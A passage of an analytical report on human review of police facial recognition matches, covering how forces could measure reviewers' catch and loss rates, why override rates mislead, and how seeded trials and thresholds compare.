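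For a serious crime, investigators may not want to lose those nine. The unit could send the detective a disputed match and say that the reviewers disagreed, so that the detective knows to look for other evidence before approaching the candidate. In a kidnapping, one reviewer could send a lead at once and another could check it while detectives made their first enquiries. The police would then avoid waiting for the second review without making an arrest on one reviewer's opinion.

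The extra staff time needed depends mainly on which decisions the second person repeats. The Metropolitan Police forwarded 3,147 matches in the first half of 2025. If an independent comparison took half an hour, checking all of them would take about 1,570 hours, or the work of about two full-time staff. If each search took an hour, the typical time for a request in South Wales, repeating the other 4,598 searches, as the Dutch would, could take about five more people.

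The Dutch arrangement would be harder to copy on a national scale. British forces search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, more than 13 times the number of images the Dutch centre received in all of 2023, including those from abroad. Forces could start by requiring independent comparisons only for matches that might lead to an arrest, and repeating failed searches only in serious cases.

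If a detective has only an hour left after one competent review, checking where the candidate was at the time of the offence may protect an innocent person better than asking a second reviewer to compare the faces.

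## Measuring whether review changes the outcome

The calculations about second reviewers assumed that one reviewer accepts 30 per cent of wrong matches and 90 per cent of right ones. To get real figures for its own officers, a police force would have to count how many right and wrong matches they accept and how many of each they reject.

| | The match is wrong | The match is right |
|---|---|---|
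| **The reviewer rejects it** | An innocent person walks on | A listed person walks on |
| **The reviewer accepts it** | Officers stop the wrong person | Officers find a listed person |

The same four outcomes occur in a retrospective search, where accepting a match means sending a detective a lead instead of stopping someone.

The catch rate is the share of wrong matches that the reviewer rejects, and the loss rate is the share of right matches they reject. A force needs to measure both, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every wrong match but also miss everyone the police were looking for.

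Police can usually tell whether an accepted match was correct, because officers check the person's identity. They can't tell whether a rejected match was correct, because nobody checks the identity of someone officers let go. Fussey and Murray therefore did not count London's rejected alerts as software errors, and reported only matches that an identity check had shown to be right or wrong.

### Measures that leave out the rejections

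The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy proposes a measure called officer precision, the share of checked matches that turn out to be right. In the London trials it was 8 of 22, or 36 per cent. This is a good measure of what happens to the people officers stop, but it leaves out everyone they let go, so an officer who accepted one obvious match and wrongly rejected ten others would score 100 per cent.

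The South Wales evaluation did the opposite, counting a match as false when the operator rejected it. Fussey and Murray calculate that 38 per cent of London's alerts were false on that definition. The definition makes the software look better when officers accept its matches too readily. At Stratford, officers accepted all five alerts and stopped the wrong person each time, so by that definition the software would have had no false alerts.

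Arrests are an even poorer guide to how well officers judge faces. In the London trials, one wrong match led to an arrest, while officers took no action after one correct match. Fussey and Murray describe six arrests in Romford that did not result from a camera alert. Shop guards had already caught two of the six for shoplifting, and three others were arrested for drug offences after running from the cameras or avoiding them.

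A force also cannot judge the system by how many alerts it produces. Longer watchlists did not always produce more alerts, although some of the London planners argued for them because more names would bring more matches. The 2017 Notting Hill Carnival produced 96 alerts from a list of 528 people, while the first day in Soho produced five from a list of 2,226. The carnival deployment used an older algorithm, and the number of alerts also depends on the crowd and how long the cameras run.

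### What the London figures can show

Identity checks confirmed that eight of London's 42 alerts were correct, which is 19 per cent of all the alerts and 36 per cent of the 22 that officers checked. The 19 per cent figure counts the 20 unchecked alerts as wrong, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the officers' skill.

Leaving out the four people whom officers lost in the crowd makes 38 alerts. If all 16 matches that officers rejected were wrong, the software produced 30 wrong matches. Officers rejected 53 per cent of these, and the other 14 led to mistaken stops. On the same assumption, stopping everyone the software flagged would have found the right person 21 per cent of the time. Review raised this to 36 per cent, so most stops were still mistaken.

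The catch rate would be lower if some of the rejected matches were correct. Three of the 16 were certainly wrong, because they paired people of different sexes or ethnicities. In the worst case, the other 13 were all correct, and officers would have rejected only three of 17 wrong matches (18 per cent) while letting 13 listed people go. That is very unlikely, but it can't be ruled out from the records.

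There is a little evidence about the missing count of mistaken rejections. At the second Romford deployment, street officers stopped three people whose matches the control room had rejected, and one of the three was the person on the watchlist. The figure is one in four if it includes the alert that the control room was too busy to review. If a quarter of the 16 final rejections were also mistakes, the catch rate would be 12 of 26, or 46 per cent, and officers would have missed four of 12 listed people. A quarter is probably too high, because street officers chose which rejected matches to pursue and may well have chosen the most convincing ones.

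Fussey and Murray conclude that human judgement of the matches was "extremely unreliable", because only eight of the 26 matches officers accepted proved right. That is a fair summary for anyone walking through Romford, but a less fair measure of the officers' skill, because the result also depends on how many of the alerts were wrong. Suppose that 80 of 100 alerts are wrong, and a reviewer rejects half of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. The reviewer still accepts 40 wrong matches and only 20 right ones.

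### Review compared with a higher threshold

Review takes officers' time, so a force should also ask whether it could get the same result by changing a setting. The four deployments in Soho and Romford allow a rough comparison, because Fussey and Murray give the similarity score for each alert. There were eight correct matches, nine mistaken stops and 16 rejected matches, excluding people lost in the crowd. The table assumes all the rejected matches were wrong, which makes 25 wrong matches.

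| Arrangement | Wrong matches removed | Mistaken stops left | Right matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.55, with review as it happened | 16 of 25 | 9 | None known |
| The same, but with the control room's decision final | 18 of 25 | 7 | At least 1 of 8 |
| Threshold of 0.60, with no review | 22 of 25 | 3 | 2 of 8 |
| Threshold of 0.60, with review as it happened | 24 of 25 | 1 | 2 of 8 |

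The second row counts the alert that the control room was too busy to review as a stop.

The higher threshold alone would have removed more wrong matches than the officers did, but it would also have removed two right ones. Combined with review, it would have left only one of the nine mistaken stops, the one that followed the alert the control room was too busy to review. Officers rejected the other two wrong matches that scored 0.60 or more, so review may still have helped at higher scores, though two cases are very little evidence.

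This calculation makes the higher threshold look better because it uses hindsight. After the two days in Soho, a commander would have seen that a threshold of 0.60 would have prevented both mistaken stops but also missed one of the only two correct matches, which was not an obvious reason to adopt it. The case for 0.60 comes mainly from Romford, where the force had better cameras and five of the six correct matches scored 0.61 or more.

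The numbers are also very small. If a threshold keeps six of eight correct matches, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share it would keep in the long run is about 35 to 97 per cent. There are no published scores for the five mistaken stops at Stratford. All four people lost in the crowd had scored below 0.60, so if any of them were on the watchlist, the higher threshold would have discarded more correct matches than the table shows.

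A force could make a fairer comparison by choosing a threshold from one set of deployments and testing it on the next.

### Why override rates mislead

An override rate is the share of alerts that reviewers reject. It is easy to calculate, and a low rate looks like evidence of deference. But it depends on the alerts as well as the reviewer. Let *w* be the share of alerts that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *m* the loss rate. The override rate is then

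*R* = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*m*

The reviewer in the earlier examples rejects 70 per cent of wrong matches and 10 per cent of right ones. If 97 of 100 alerts are wrong, this reviewer rejects about 68. If only two are wrong, the reviewer rejects about 11. The number falls because more of the alerts are right, not because the reviewer has become more deferential.

This is why the South Wales rates are hard to interpret. Operators accepted 3 per cent of alerts at the Champions League final and all six at the Liam Gallagher concert, but a far larger share of the alerts at the final were wrong. The difference in rates is therefore not evidence that operators judged faces better at one event than at the other.

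Two reviewers can also have the same override rate but very different skill. If half of 100 alerts are wrong, a good reviewer might reject 45 wrong matches and five correct ones, while someone tossing a coin would reject about 25 of each. Both would have an override rate of about 50 per cent.

Fussey and colleagues found it striking that London officers tended to agree with the algorithm when its matches had a high chance of not being verifiably correct. Their descriptions of how officers reached decisions are good evidence of deference, but the officers' acceptance of 26 out of 42 matches is much weaker evidence. To measure deference, a force would have to show officers the same pairs of faces with and without saying that the software had matched them.

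The formula also shows that, if a mistaken stop and a missed suspect count equally, review does more good than harm only when *wc* is greater than (1 − *w*)*m*. For the reviewer above, this means that more than one alert in eight must be wrong. In today's London deployments, the recorded share of wrong alerts is closer to one in 180. A force may think that a mistaken stop is much worse than a missed suspect, or much less bad, but it still needs both rates to work out whether review does more good than harm.

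### A test with known answers

The most reliable way to measure both rates is a seeded trial, in which the force mixes alerts it already knows to be right or wrong in with the real ones reviewers see. A blue watchlist of volunteers can supply the correct matches.

Wrong matches take more work to arrange. The force could recruit volunteers and use its own software to find their lookalikes among photographs of other consenting participants. It would then put each lookalike's photograph on the watchlist under an invented name. When the volunteer walked past, the system would raise a false alert as convincing as a real one. Such pairs are rare at London's present threshold, so the force would need a large collection of photographs.

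The volunteers should come from outside the force, because officers will recognise colleagues, and people match familiar faces much better than unfamiliar ones. Someone in the control room has to know which alerts are seeded, so that a team doesn't chase a volunteer while a wanted person walks past. The person who knows should not be the reviewer or anyone the reviewer is likely to consult.

Hiding the similarity score in a randomly chosen half of the trials would show how much the score influences officers. Telling operators to ignore it did not work in South Wales. The force could hide the offence on the watchlist entry in the same way.

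The system should log when each alert appears, when the reviewer decides and when anyone radios a description. In London, the description sometimes went out before the reviewer had decided. The same log would show whether reviewers accept more wrong matches after a long quiet spell, or when they decide in two seconds instead of ten.

Reviewers should also write down a reason for every decision, whether they accept or reject the match. A colleague can later check a specific reason such as "the ears differ", but not "looks like him". If a force finds "looks like him" beside most of its accepted matches, its officers may be relying on general resemblance rather than comparing individual features.

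The force also needs to follow up real rejections, but without stopping the people concerned, because an officer who has decided that a match is wrong has no good reason to make a stranger prove it. Specialist examiners could compare the two pictures without knowing the reviewer's decision. Prison records might prove a match wrong by showing that the person on the watchlist was locked up at the time. The force would have to make these checks before the 31-day limit for deleting false alerts. Examiners make mistakes too, so the result would be an estimate of the loss rate, not a verified count.

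Seeded trials would probably make officers look better than they are on an ordinary day, and this bias is hard to remove. People notice mismatches more easily when they see more of them, and adding one seeded wrong match for every ten real alerts would raise the share of wrong alerts in London from about half of one per cent to about 9 per cent. Officers may also take more care if they know that some alerts are tests.

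Retrospective searches are much easier to test because nobody has to walk past a camera. The unit could add images to the reviewer's daily work from old cases in which DNA or fingerprints had identified the offender. For half of these searches, it could remove the offender's photographs from the gallery, so that every candidate on the list would be wrong. The reviewer could not tell the test cases from the others.

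### How many trials are enough

Suppose that officers review 30 seeded wrong matches and reject every one. The result looks excellent, but it leaves a good deal of room for error. If *p* is the true share of wrong matches that officers miss, the chance of no misses in 30 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Officers who missed nearly one wrong match in ten would therefore still get a perfect result about one time in 20. To rule out a miss rate above 1 per cent, a force would need about 300 trials with no misses.

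| Seeded wrong matches, all rejected | Miss rate that the result can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

London police ran about 30 live deployments a month in the first eight months of 2026. If the force seeded one wrong match at each, it would have about 30 results in a month and 300 in ten months. An officer who worked one deployment a week would need about seven months to see 30 seeded matches, so a live test can measure the force as a whole but would be slow to assess individual officers.

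The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty alerts from the same three volunteers would mainly show whether officers could tell those three people from their lookalikes. In the small South Wales trial, one volunteer may have accounted for about three in ten of the misses.

A force would need even more trials to compare two ways of working, such as hiding scores from officers and showing them. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, labels changed the share of mismatches that volunteers accepted by eight percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, a force would need about 400 seeded wrong matches in each group. It could reach that number more easily by replaying recorded alerts to officers in a training room. It would still need some live trials to measure how much worse officers do under pressure, because a replay lacks the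 noise, the hurry and the colleague already getting out of the van.

### What the European trials tested

Yeung and Li compared trials of live facial recognition in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice. Computer Weekly reports that none produced clear evidence of how much the technology helped police locate and arrest suspects.

The British forces searched for people who were actually wanted. Yeung and Li think this makes the word "trial" seriously questionable, since the people officers stopped faced the same consequences as in any other police operation. Searching for wanted people also meant that the forces could not count the people on the watchlist who walked past without triggering an alert.

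The trials in Berlin and Nice used volunteers, so the organisers knew who should cause an alert. They tested how well the software matched faces, but left out the officers who would have to act on the matches. Nice had only eight volunteers. Even if the system had recognised all eight, it might still miss almost a third of people. In Berlin, the organisers did not tell volunteers that the transmitters they carried would record their speed and temperature, and the volunteers mixed with passers-by who had not agreed to take part. A force running seeded trials would need to tell volunteers what data it collects and handle passers-by's consent better.

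Yeung and Li argue that police need exceptionally strong evidence of benefits to justify a technology that intrudes so far on people's rights. They want tests of the whole arrangement, including whether officers can turn an alert into a lawful and useful stop. They worry that without such tests, trials become "show trials" that legitimise a decision to buy the software. They also criticise the National Physical Laboratory for not explaining how it concluded from the London trials that the technology would help make the city safer.

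Both British forces responded by citing the laboratory's testing. This reasonably answers the complaint about missed matches, but not the complaint about the whole arrangement, because the laboratory did not test the officers.

The forces could also cite more than 1,300 arrests in London between the start of 2024 and the time of the reply. To show what the cameras contributed, the forces would need to know how many of those people the same officers would have found without them. A force could choose at random which days to use the cameras, then compare how many people on the watchlist its officers found on days with and without them. Seeded trials on the camera days would show how much the reviewers added.

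Forces that are new to the technology have the best opportunity to measure whether review changes the outcome. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote in August 2026 that a growing number of forces were introducing live facial recognition with no experience of using it in public. These forces could test their reviewers on volunteers before the first deployment, while they can still easily change the threshold, the screen or the people watching it.
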